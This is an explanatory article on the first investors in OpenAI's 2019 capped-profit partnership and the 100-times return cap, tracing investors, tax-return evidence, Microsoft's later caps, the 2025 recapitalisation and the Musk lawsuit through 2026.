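# The first investors in OpenAI's capped-profit partnership of 2019

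## Why OpenAI sought investors, and what the 100-times cap meant

On 11 March 2019, the American artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit limited partnership. OpenAI had been a nonprofit since its founding in December 2015 and had relied on donations. The new partnership could take money from investors but limited how much each could earn, and any profit above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. The announcement named the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as investors, "among others", and set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment (OpenAI, 2019).

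### The need for money, 2015–2018

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a charity that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI systems that outperform people at most tasks. There was talk of $1 billion in donations at the launch, but contributions from 2016 to 2018 totaled $96.9 million, according to tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

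OpenAI's spending more than quadrupled from 2016 to 2018. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's Form 990s (the annual tax returns of US charities), lists expenses of $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. OpenAI spent $30.6 million of the 2018 total on cloud computing, about twice what it spent on salaries and benefits.

The founders expected these bills to grow a great deal. In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and its researchers found that the system kept improving as they gave it more computing power. In an email that July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He estimated that AGI would ultimately need at most $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published the email in a timeline responding to a lawsuit by Musk. The messages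 in the timeline date from the time, but OpenAI chose which ones to include.

Pay was the other pressure on OpenAI to seek investors. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people over compensation and almost nothing else. He also said the wealthy people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By then the founders had considered and dropped an initial coin offering (a public sale of newly created digital tokens), which Musk opposed. Altman was working on a structure that would not need a public offering.

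Musk resigned from the board on 21 February 2018, according to the nonprofit's tax return. OpenAI (2025) said in its court answer to Musk's suit that he quit because the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit company or merge OpenAI into Tesla, and that he never honoured a $1 billion pledge. Musk testified in April 2026 that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017, and that he gave $38 million as well as his reputation and ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 he had said he donated $100 million. If all $38 million arrived by the end of 2018, it made up about two-fifths of OpenAI's donations up to then.

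OpenAI's financial records differ on how short of money this left it. Contributions on the 2018 tax return rose to $49.9 million, from $33.2 million the year before. But $20 million of that was a 2017 pledge that OpenAI received in 2018, according to its *Schedule O (Form 990 or 990-EZ)*. The audited accounts count the pledge in 2017 and so show 2018 revenue of only $30.0 million, about $21.6 million less than OpenAI spent. Even so, Altman wrote to Musk on 17 December 2018 that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". The partnership already existed on paper by then, and Altman, who gave no breakdown, may have been counting investors' money.

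OpenAI lacked the $10 billion its founders estimated AGI would require, though it does not seem to have been close to running out of cash. Nine days after Altman's email, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### How the partnership worked

OpenAI set up the partnership almost six months before announcing it. In its 2025 court answer, OpenAI admitted Musk's allegation that OpenAI LP was formed under Delaware law on 19 September 2018, "originally as SummerSafe, L.P." Elsewhere in the filing, OpenAI said the partnership was formed on that date "as OpenAI L.P.", but it also denied a nearly identical allegation by Musk, so SummerSafe is the better-supported original name. The tax returns do not settle the point because Schedule R, where a charity reports its related organisations, has no field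 for a founding date or a former name. The 2018 return confirms only that the nonprofit had a related entity by the end of that year.

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners have a financial interest but no control. The OpenAI nonprofit acted as general partner through OpenAI GP LLC, a company that it wholly owned and that was formed on the same day as the partnership. OpenAI's *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2022) shows this chain of control. The limited partners were the investors and the employees. Employees received interests in the partnership much as start-up staff receive shares.

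Most of OpenAI's work moved from the nonprofit to the partnership. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees when it was announced, and the nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The number of people on the nonprofit's payroll during the year fell from 113 in 2018 to 11 in 2020. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the nonprofit reported research such as the language model GPT-3 as something it had achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." That control also mattered for tax, because a charity can risk its exemption by running a business with private investors. In a supplement to one of its returns, the nonprofit stated that it had no written joint-venture policy for the partnership but "took extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status".

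The papers that investors and employees signed opened with a warning in a large purple box. Everyone who signed agreed that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a later document for an affiliated company, contains a fuller warning that the company "may never make a profit" and may put all of its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything. The 2019 text may have differed in detail.

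OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, which on a board of eight meant at most three people. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI said included decisions about payouts. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the board as employees of the partnership. Hoffman was an outside director, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether the limit covered a director whose foundation had invested, as his had.

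OpenAI's web page now lists Shivon Zilis among the eight members, but Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), reporting at the time, listed Sue Yoon instead. The 2019 tax return also lists Yoon and not Zilis, so OpenAI has probably edited the page since.

Profits would go first to investors and employees, up to their caps, and then to the nonprofit. OpenAI did not yet know where the profits would come from. It had no plans to focus on commercial products and hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". It also reserved the right to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would squeeze out safety work, even if investors then received little or nothing. In a draft reply to Musk in October 2022, which OpenAI later published, its leadership wrote that the structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

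### What an investor could earn

OpenAI negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner, so the company had no single cap. The 100-times cap applied to investors in the first round. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress, since later investors would take less risk. The announcement gave no figure for employees.

An example shows how the cap would bind. Suppose an investor puts in $50 million when the company's valuation is $1 billion, and gets about 5% of it. (The share is exactly 5% if the $1 billion includes the new money, and slightly less if it does not.) A simple model of the payout is:

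payout = the smaller of (share × company value) and (100 × investment)

The second term is a fixed ceiling, here 100 × $50 million = $5 billion. A 5% share reaches this ceiling when the company is worth $100 billion, and beyond that point the investor gains nothing more. In practice, a growing company issues new interests to later investors and staff, which shrinks earlier investors' percentage, an effect called dilution. If the share has halved to 2.5%, the company must be worth $200 billion before the investor reaches the ceiling.

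| Company value | Payout on a 5% share | Excess to the nonprofit | Payout on a 2.5% share | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | none | $1.25 billion | none |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | none | $2.5 billion | none |
| $200 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | none |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Without dilution, a first-round investor reaches the cap when the company is worth 100 times its valuation at the time of investing, whether they invested $1 million or $50 million. Dilution raises that threshold, so the more capital OpenAI raised from others, the more valuable it had to become before the cap limited the first investors' returns.

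The model simplifies by treating the company's market value as if it were divided among the partners. A partnership pays its partners through distributions, normally out of profits, and the cap limited the total an investor could receive this way. A company valued at $100 billion may be losing money and paying its partners nothing, and the nonprofit's directors had no obligation to pay out even when there was cash to distribute. The table therefore shows the most each share could be worth under the cap if the company's whole value eventually reached its partners.

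OpenAI announced the cap as a multiple of the original investment, with no reference to time, so the annual return it allowed depended on how long investors waited. An investor who received 100 times the original sum after ten years would have earned about 58% a year. After twenty years, the same multiple comes to about 26% a year, which is still an excellent return.

### The 2019 argument over the size of the cap

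The 100-times figure drew immediate criticism. Nonprofit Quarterly, a charity-sector magazine, put the word "only" in quotation marks when it reported that first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money. It also suggested calling the arrangement "partial inurement", a mocking reference to the US tax rule that a charity's earnings may not benefit insiders.

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan took a more measured view in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote the day after the announcement and published later with some edits. He compared the cap with other venture returns, writing that 100 times was about what an early backer of a really good start-up receives, and less than the return on the very few that become giants. By that comparison, the cap would rarely limit the return on an ordinary success. The arithmetic above supports this, since the company would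 have to grow a hundredfold, and more after dilution, before the cap reduced a first-round investor's return.

OpenAI answered that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". The company had no product and no clear route to revenue, and investors might well lose everything. OpenAI also expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so that most of the gain would still pass to the nonprofit. This would require a very large success. For the investor in the example, an undiluted 5% share would be worth ten times the ceiling if the company reached $1 trillion, and a hundred times at $10 trillion.

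The two sides therefore had different futures in mind. The critics were right that the cap would do almost nothing if OpenAI became merely a successful technology company, but it would move enormous sums to the charity if OpenAI built AGI and captured a good part of the economic value. Irpan noticed that people who thought AGI a serious possibility in the near term tended to accept the partnership as a necessary way to pay for computers and staff, while many of the others suspected that OpenAI did not believe its own argument and simply wanted to stay solvent.

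Irpan also recorded the objection that OpenAI, having already turned from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, could change the terms again, say from 100 times to 1,000. Another objection was that directors with a stake could use their wealth to sway the rest of the board. The voting rules partly addressed the worry about directors. OpenAI had promised very little about keeping the terms, and its announcement warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI did so in October 2025, when, as its *Our structure* describes, the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the cap ended with the old structure.

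## Who invested in the first round, and how much

OpenAI's announcement named Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation but gave no amounts for either. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, named the same two that July and wrote only that the round "included" them, so his list, like OpenAI's, may be incomplete. These two almost certainly took part, but the evidence on how much they invested is weaker. Khosla Ventures' amount comes from its founder's recollection seven years later, and the figure for Hoffman's foundation is a year-end valuation in a tax return.

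### Khosla Ventures

Vinod Khosla, who founded the firm, said in a March 2026 podcast interview with Fortune that he had invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, puts the resulting stake at 5%, which is $50 million divided by $1 billion.

Khosla called the $50 million the largest initial investment he had made in 40 years "by a factor of two", so his previous record was presumably about $25 million. He also said it was the only time in Khosla Ventures' roughly 20-year history that he had sent fund investors a letter of apology with an investment. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that the letter told them he was going ahead but "realized how foolhardy this looks". The letter suggests that the money came from one of the firm's funds, since Khosla would have had no reason to apologise to fund investors for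 spending his own money.

The money must have gone into OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm. Lazarus writes that it went into "what was, at the time, a nonprofit", but that cannot be right, because a nonprofit has no owners and so has no stake to sell. Khosla gave no date for his investment, but he probably made it between the partnership's formation in September 2018 and the announcement the following March.

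Khosla's reasons were partly geopolitical. Google had strong AI research, and the Chinese company Baidu had opened a site near Google's California headquarters and was recruiting engineers there. Khosla said he wanted another AI effort in the West and did not want China to use AI to dominate the West.

Khosla's account is less reliable on OpenAI's financial position at the time. He said that Musk had held the team "hostage" by withholding promised money and that Altman had "no other source". But Hoffman's foundation invested in the same round, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Khosla also said he "wasn't privy" to the earlier disputes inside OpenAI and that listeners should take his view of them with a grain of salt.

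The $50 million figure is probably right, because Khosla was describing his own firm's investment, and an unusually memorable one. But it comes from his recollection, not from a deal document.

### Reid Hoffman's foundation

Hoffman invested through the Aphorism Foundation, a private charitable foundation where he is president, treasurer and a director. He was also a director of the OpenAI nonprofit, so he had a role on both sides of the deal.

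US private foundations list their investments in a public tax return, Form 990-PF, which they file each year. The foundation's return for 2019, available on Siviq, a website that republishes this tax data, lists "SUMMERSAFE (FKA OPENAI)" with a fair value of $14,635,685 at the end of the year. "FKA" means "formerly known as", but the foundation seems to have reversed the names, since SummerSafe was probably the earlier one. Elsewhere in the return, the foundation calls the investment "OPENAI, LP".

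The $14.6 million is the stake's fair value, an estimate of what it would have sold for at the end of 2019, not the price the foundation paid. The form also has a column for book value, which can show what an investor paid, but the foundation entered the same number in both columns for every investment on this schedule. The price could have been higher or lower than $14.6 million, because the foundation's share of the partnership's losses may have reduced the stake's value by the end of the year, and Microsoft's investment that July may have raised it. At the $1 billion valuation Khosla described, $14.6 million would have bought about 1.5% of the company.

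#### When the foundation bought the stake

The return's list of "controlled entities" also offers a clue to the date. It has three partnerships: OpenAI LP, an investment vehicle called Neoteny 3 Co-Investment I, and RBP Catalyst Fund. The foundation reported transfers of $19,500 for Neoteny in both 2019 and 2020. The value of its Neoteny holding rose by exactly that amount in 2020, so the reported transfers appear to track real payments. The foundation reported no transfer for OpenAI LP in 2019.

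If that blank means zero, the foundation paid for its stake in the last months of 2018. The entry's name also suggests this, because an investor who signed after the public announcement would have had little reason to record the partnership as SummerSafe. A purchase in 2018 would also help explain why Altman was so relaxed about money that December. But the evidence is thin, and the blank may be an oversight. The foundation's 2018 return should show whether it already held the stake. ProPublica's *Aphorism Foundation* links to that return but has no extracted figures for the year.

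#### What "controlled entity" means

One question on the form is whether the foundation owned a controlled entity at any time during the year. US tax law defines control of a partnership as owning more than half of its profits or capital. Hoffman's foundation can hardly have owned that much of OpenAI LP, since Khosla put in $50 million for about 5%.

The foundation's return is also evidence against majority ownership. The foundation answered "no" when asked whether its stake in OpenAI LP was an "excess business holding". US law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of any business, so a majority stake would normally break that limit. The foundation may have listed OpenAI LP out of caution because Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board, but it gave no reason. The listing is not evidence that Hoffman or his foundation controlled OpenAI.

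#### The stake disappears from the returns

The OpenAI entry appears in the 2019 schedule of investments and in none of the next four.

| Year | OpenAI among year-end investments | OpenAI LP among controlled entities | Foundation's total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Yes, at $14.6 million | Yes | $811 million |
| 2020 | No | Yes | $992 million |
| 2021 | No | No | $1,220 million |
| 2022 | No | No list in the return | $1,051 million |
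| 2023 | No | No list in the return | $1,052 million |

The two parts of the 2020 return are compatible because the investment schedule covers what the foundation held on 31 December, while the list of controlled entities covers anything it held during the year. If the foundation gave up a stake partway through 2020, the stake would be missing from the schedule but still appear on the list. Neoteny 3 followed this pattern in the Siviq copy of the 2021 return, where it is gone from the schedule but still on the list. RBP Catalyst Fund also left the schedule, in 2022, but Siviq shows no list of controlled entities for that year. The foundation was evidently not consistent about the list, and it may have copied the 2020 entry for OpenAI LP from the year before.

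OpenAI's absence from the 2020 schedule is probably not a clerical error. The 50 investments in Siviq's copy add up to $598,809,794, which matches the total on the foundation's balance sheet. The foundation also gives each holding a number and keeps it from year to year. OpenAI was number 51 in 2019, and the 2020 schedule skips from 50 to 52. Ten holdings were new in 2020, and none has OpenAI or SummerSafe in its name. The foundation did not leave out small holdings either, since its 2021 schedule includes one worth $25,000.

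So the foundation had probably stopped holding the stake directly by the end of 2020. The returns do not explain how. Several routes are possible:

- **A sale.** The foundation reported its 2020 sales in three broad groups, such as "alternative investments", so a sale of the OpenAI stake would not appear by name. The alternative investments group shows a net loss of $5.3 million, which gives no sign of a large profit on OpenAI, but gains and losses within the group may have offset each other. Hoffman could not lawfully have been the buyer, because US law bars almost all sales between a private foundation and the people who run it.
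- **A gift to another charity.** This is less likely. The foundation paid out $9.6 million in grants in 2020, well below the $14.6 million at which it had valued the stake a year earlier.
- **A move into a fund.** The foundation invests in dozens of funds and lists only their names, so a stake inside one of them would be invisible in its return.

Nothing in the later returns indicates that the stake reappeared. The 2023 schedule in Siviq lists 87 entries, including direct holdings in other technology companies, but not OpenAI. For 2024, ProPublica reports total assets of $1.06 billion, within 1% of the figures for the two previous years, although OpenAI's valuation rose severalfold in that period. The foundation carries nearly all its investments at fair value, so its assets would probably have jumped if it had still owned a substantial part of its original stake.

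### Y Combinator

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman ran until 2019, is the best-supported candidate for one of the unnamed "others". Altman testified in 2026 that he had held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. OpenAI had disclosed this interest in 2023, when its web page on its structure described a small investment that a Y Combinator fund made before Altman joined OpenAI full-time.

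That description gives a rough date. Altman left his post as president of Y Combinator in March 2019, around the time of the announcement, so an investment in the partnership before then would belong to the first round. This is an inference from a loosely worded sentence. OpenAI called the investment small but did not give the amount or say which terms the fund received.

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it named YC Research, Y Combinator's separate research charity, as one of its donors. A donation by YC Research would not have given Y Combinator or Altman any share in the later partnership.

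### Names that do not belong in the round

**Microsoft** invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after the announcement. OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the initial round. Microsoft had its own return cap, which OpenAI declined to disclose. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority".

**The donors of 2015**, whom people sometimes mistake for OpenAI's first investors, gave or pledged money to a charity and received no equity in return. OpenAI's launch announcement named Musk, Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys among them. Hoffman counts as both a donor and a first-round investor only because his foundation later made a separate investment.

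Musk donated about $38 million, nearly as much as Khosla invested, but he got no stake either. In his lawsuit, he asked that any damages go to the OpenAI nonprofit rather than to him. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Lichtenberg that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends a gift can generally only stop giving, unless the gift was obtained by fraud.

In May 2023, **Sound Ventures**, the firm of the actor Ashton Kutcher and the music manager Guy Oseary, announced an AI fund that held a stake in OpenAI. That was four years after the first round, and there is no good reason to think the firm took part in it.

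Some investment databases list a $1 billion round in January 2021, led by Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. The foundation's tax returns make this very hard to believe. It began that year with total assets of $992 million, only $16 million of it in cash. At the end of the year it listed no OpenAI holding, and its largest new investment was $30 million in the delivery company GoBrands. The database entry probably mistakenly combines the investors named in March 2019 with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested that July.

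### The size of the round

OpenAI did not announce a total. Khosla's $50 million and the foundation's $14.6 million add up to about $65 million, but the first is a purchase price and the second a later valuation, so the sum is rough. Money from Y Combinator and any other investors would add to it. If Khosla's figure is right, his firm probably supplied most of the known investment.

| Investor | Amount | Source | Confidence |
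|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | $50 million | OpenAI named the firm; Khosla gave the amount in the interview that Lazarus and Lichtenberg report | Very high that it took part; fairly high for the amount |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | Price unknown; valued at $14.6 million at the end of 2019 | OpenAI named Hoffman's foundation; the valuation is from its 2019 tax return, in Siviq | Very high that it took part; low for any estimate of the price |
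| Y Combinator fund | Unknown, but "small" | OpenAI's 2023 web page and Altman's 2026 testimony | High that it invested; moderate that it did so in the first round |
| Other investors | Unknown | OpenAI's phrase "among others" | High that at least one existed, possibly only Y Combinator |

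## What became of the cap and the early stakes, 2019–2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, and an exhibit names several early investors whom OpenAI had referred to only as "among others". The Next Web reported that it lists Khosla Ventures at $50 million, Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation at $50 million, the University of Michigan at $20 million, a Y Combinator fund at $10 million and the trust of Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, at $3 million. All five invested before Microsoft, and together they put in $133 million, about twice the $65 million that Khosla's recollection and the Aphorism Foundation's tax return suggest.

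The exhibit supports Khosla's figure. The Aphorism Foundation's is harder to explain, because its tax return listed the OpenAI stake at only $14.6 million at the end of 2019. If the foundation had already paid $50 million, it had written off about 70% within months of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which is hard to believe. Perhaps it had promised $50 million and paid only part. A large commitment would fit what Altman told colleagues in October 2022, that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would, at a moment that was "pretty existential". Heath quotes the message from the court documents in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

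The exhibit also gives Michigan's stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion. This is almost certainly the cap on Michigan's return, since it is exactly 100 times the $20 million invested. The target redemption amount for Microsoft's investments likewise equals the sum of their caps. The Next Web and Richmond (2026), in *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion*, treated the $2 billion as the stake's current value.

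### Lower caps for Microsoft and later investors

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 carried a cap of 20 times, or $20 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. The lawyers also state that OpenAI left the multiple out of its announcement at Microsoft's request, which would explain why OpenAI declined to disclose it to Kahn that month. Heath's heading puts the cap at $500 billion, but in the filing that figure comes from a conversation in November 2018, before the deal.

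In an email of 14 July quoted by Gizmodo, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that even the lower cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic".

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, which neither company announced, and $10 billion in 2023. Returns on both were capped at six times the investment. Altman had hinted at this in 2021 when, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, he said the cap was "single digits now".

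| Investment | Amount | Return cap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, five known investors | $133 million | 100 times | $13.3 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first | $60 billion |

The first row assumes that all five investors had the 100-times cap, but the exhibit directly confirms this only for Michigan. Microsoft's three ceilings add up to $92 billion. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of exactly that amount on its $13 billion investment, so the multiples in the lawyers' filing are very likely right.

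According to the filing, the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had collected all their capped returns, which came to $261 billion. The first round accounted for $13.3 billion, or about 5% of that. Its 100-times multiple had drawn the criticism in 2019, but by 2023 nearly all of the returns that the nonprofit had to wait for investors to collect came from later investments, which had much lower multiples but involved far more money.

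### The 20% annual increase

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* noted that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change.

The trial confirmed that Microsoft's cap was set to rise. A footnote in the January 2023 memo showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, enough to double the cap in just under four years. California Insider reported that the target would also rise with inflation.

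It is less certain whether first-round investors got the same increase. The Economist described it as a change to the 100-times cap, but the lawyers' filing mentions it only for Microsoft's 2023 investment. If it applied to Khosla Ventures, the firm's $5 billion ceiling rose to $6 billion in 2025. After 13 increases, the multiple would have passed 1,000, the number in the objection Irpan recorded in 2019.

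### Share sales and later purchases

Early holders may have had chances to cash out. Messages from October 2022 in Heath's column mention a tender offer, an organised sale of existing holders' interests. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would take part on condition that he did not back competing AI developers.

The later sales described in *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026) were by employees. This website, an outside reconstruction presented as a leaked cap table, reports that SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of stock from current and former staff, and that staff sold about $6.6 billion in October 2025. It does not name any first-round investor as a seller, though they may have sold privately.

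The same website lists Khosla Ventures among the buyers in a funding round of about $300 million in April 2023, when OpenAI was worth $27–29 billion. If that is right, the firm has spent more than $50 million on OpenAI in total, and part of its current stake never had the 100-times cap. The website does not give the size of the firm's purchase.

### How the cap ended

By 2024, new investors were requiring OpenAI to change its structure as a condition of their funding. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to repay that year's $6.6 billion round, plus 9% interest, if it did not restructure within two years.

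In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept the removal of the caps, which mattered most to investors. The for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and everyone would hold ordinary stock. Altman argued that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. The Information wrote that early backers such as Khosla Ventures would hold equity with a "theoretically limitless upside".

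The plan needed the agreement of Microsoft and of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) stated that Microsoft supported it. The holdings at closing, from OpenAI's page on its structure, were:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group PBC | Value at about $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the former OpenAI nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
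| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The first-round investors' stakes are included in the 47%. To convert capped interests into ordinary shares, OpenAI had to decide how many shares each interest was worth, and a capped interest is worth less than an uncapped one. OpenAI's page does not give the exchange rate for first-round investors or any other holders.

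Microsoft's result offers a hint. Its old ceiling was $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one 20% increase, and reaching it would have taken years of payouts. In the exchange, Microsoft received shares worth $135 billion, more than its capped interest could ever have paid at that point. However, the two companies renegotiated other rights in the same deal, and Microsoft's consent was very valuable to OpenAI.

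### What Khosla's stake is worth

Lazarus wrote in March 2026 that Khosla's "$50 million check for 5% of the company" was probably worth billions. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that month at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. A full 5% of that would be $42.6 billion, more than eight times the old $5 billion ceiling.

Khosla Ventures cannot still own 5% from its first investment alone. Four of the rounds that *The $852B Cap Table Mess* lists, from Microsoft's $10 billion in 2023 to the round of March 2026, would by themselves have diluted a 5% stake to about 2.3%, if each valuation included the new money. That figure doesn't count dilution from Microsoft's first two investments, employees' interests or the OpenAI Foundation's shares.

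The old cap is another reason to expect a smaller stake. Just before the recapitalisation, the first-round interest could have paid out at most $5 billion, or $6 billion if the 20% increase applied. That is 1.0–1.2% of a company valued at $500 billion. OpenAI may have given the investor more than the cap allowed, as it seems to have done with Microsoft, but a 5% stake would have been worth $25 billion, about $20 billion above the cap.

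*The $852B Cap Table Mess* puts Khosla's return far lower, at 30 times the original $50 million, or $1.5 billion, which is about 0.18% of OpenAI. With a stake that small, the old cap would not have limited the firm's return until OpenAI was worth about $2.8 trillion, so removing it would have gained the firm nothing so far.

That estimate is probably out of date. The website's April 2023 entry describes Khosla's bet as "already worth 30x", and its 2026 table still lists 30 times, although OpenAI's valuation had risen about thirtyfold since 2023. Five per cent of the 2023 valuation of $29 billion is $1.45 billion, so the $1.5 billion looks like the stake's undiluted value in 2023, carried forward by mistake. The table gives no percentage for Khosla, but it does for Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital, whose multiples follow from their percentages.

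| Assumption about the original stake | Share in 2026 | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No dilution at all | 5% | $42.6 billion |
| Dilution from the four rounds only | 2.3% | $20 billion |
| Shares worth $5 billion at the recapitalisation, then diluted by the 2026 round | 0.86% | $7.3 billion |
| *The $852B Cap Table Mess* | 0.18% | $1.5 billion |

At this valuation, a share of about 0.59% is worth $5 billion, the old ceiling on Khosla Ventures' stake. If the firm's original investment now amounts to a larger share, the end of the cap has already lifted its stake above that ceiling. The third row seems the most reasonable guess and would put the stake about $2 billion above the ceiling on paper, but it depends on an assumed exchange rate.

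The website's figure of "140x" for Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, whom it calls angel investors of 2015, is not credible. According to its own account of 2015, there were "no investors, no equity, no cap table", and the money the two men gave then was a donation. The website also credits early angels with returns of up to 140 times in April 2023, when no investor could have received more than 100 times. Hoffman's foundation did invest later, but the court exhibit lists that investment as $50 million, while the website gives about $10 million for the two men together. Thiel is not among the five investors in The Next Web's report of the exhibit.

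### The dispute over removing the cap

Critics objected that OpenAI was giving investors the charity's future gains above the caps. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argued that investors probably would not have pushed to remove the caps unless they expected returns to reach them. It also warned that unlimited returns would change the company's incentives, which the caps were meant to protect from the pursuit of profit.

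If OpenAI's whole $852 billion value eventually reached its owners and the caps still totalled $261 billion, the charity would have received the remaining $591 billion, compared with about $222 billion from a 26% holding. This rough calculation overstates the charity's loss, because it ignores employees' interests, the investors who joined after 2023 and the annual increases in the caps. Fifteen increases of 20% would have raised Microsoft's $92 billion ceiling alone to about $1.4 trillion, if OpenAI had paid none of it by then. The 2023 changes had already greatly reduced the charity's claim.

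OpenAI replies that the OpenAI Foundation now shares in any increase in value alongside everyone else. Under the 2023 terms, the Foundation would have received 2% of profits until the outside investors had their full returns, so it is much better off now if OpenAI turns out to be only moderately profitable. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That takes growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI says this positions the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. But OpenAI does not state on its page how many shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the old claim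 it replaces.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he didn't know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made.

### *Musk v. Altman* and the planned listing

Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk wanted his lawsuit to bring the nonprofit up to $134 billion and to unwind the 2025 conversion. Unwinding it might have turned the early investors' shares back into capped interests.

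In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had been entitled to convert. It also left the early investors' shares unchanged.

OpenAI has since tried to raise money at a valuation above the $852 billion of its last completed round. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by the end of October it had lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) put the amount secured by early November at about $11 billion. On 2 December, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that the company was still having difficulty closing the round.

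The company has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for the AI race*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the listing has been pushed back to the first half of 2027. A listing would give the early stakes a public price, but it may not reveal their size. A US prospectus must name outside shareholders who own more than 5% of the company. Khosla Ventures probably owns much less, so its holding may stay private unless it sells shares in the offering.
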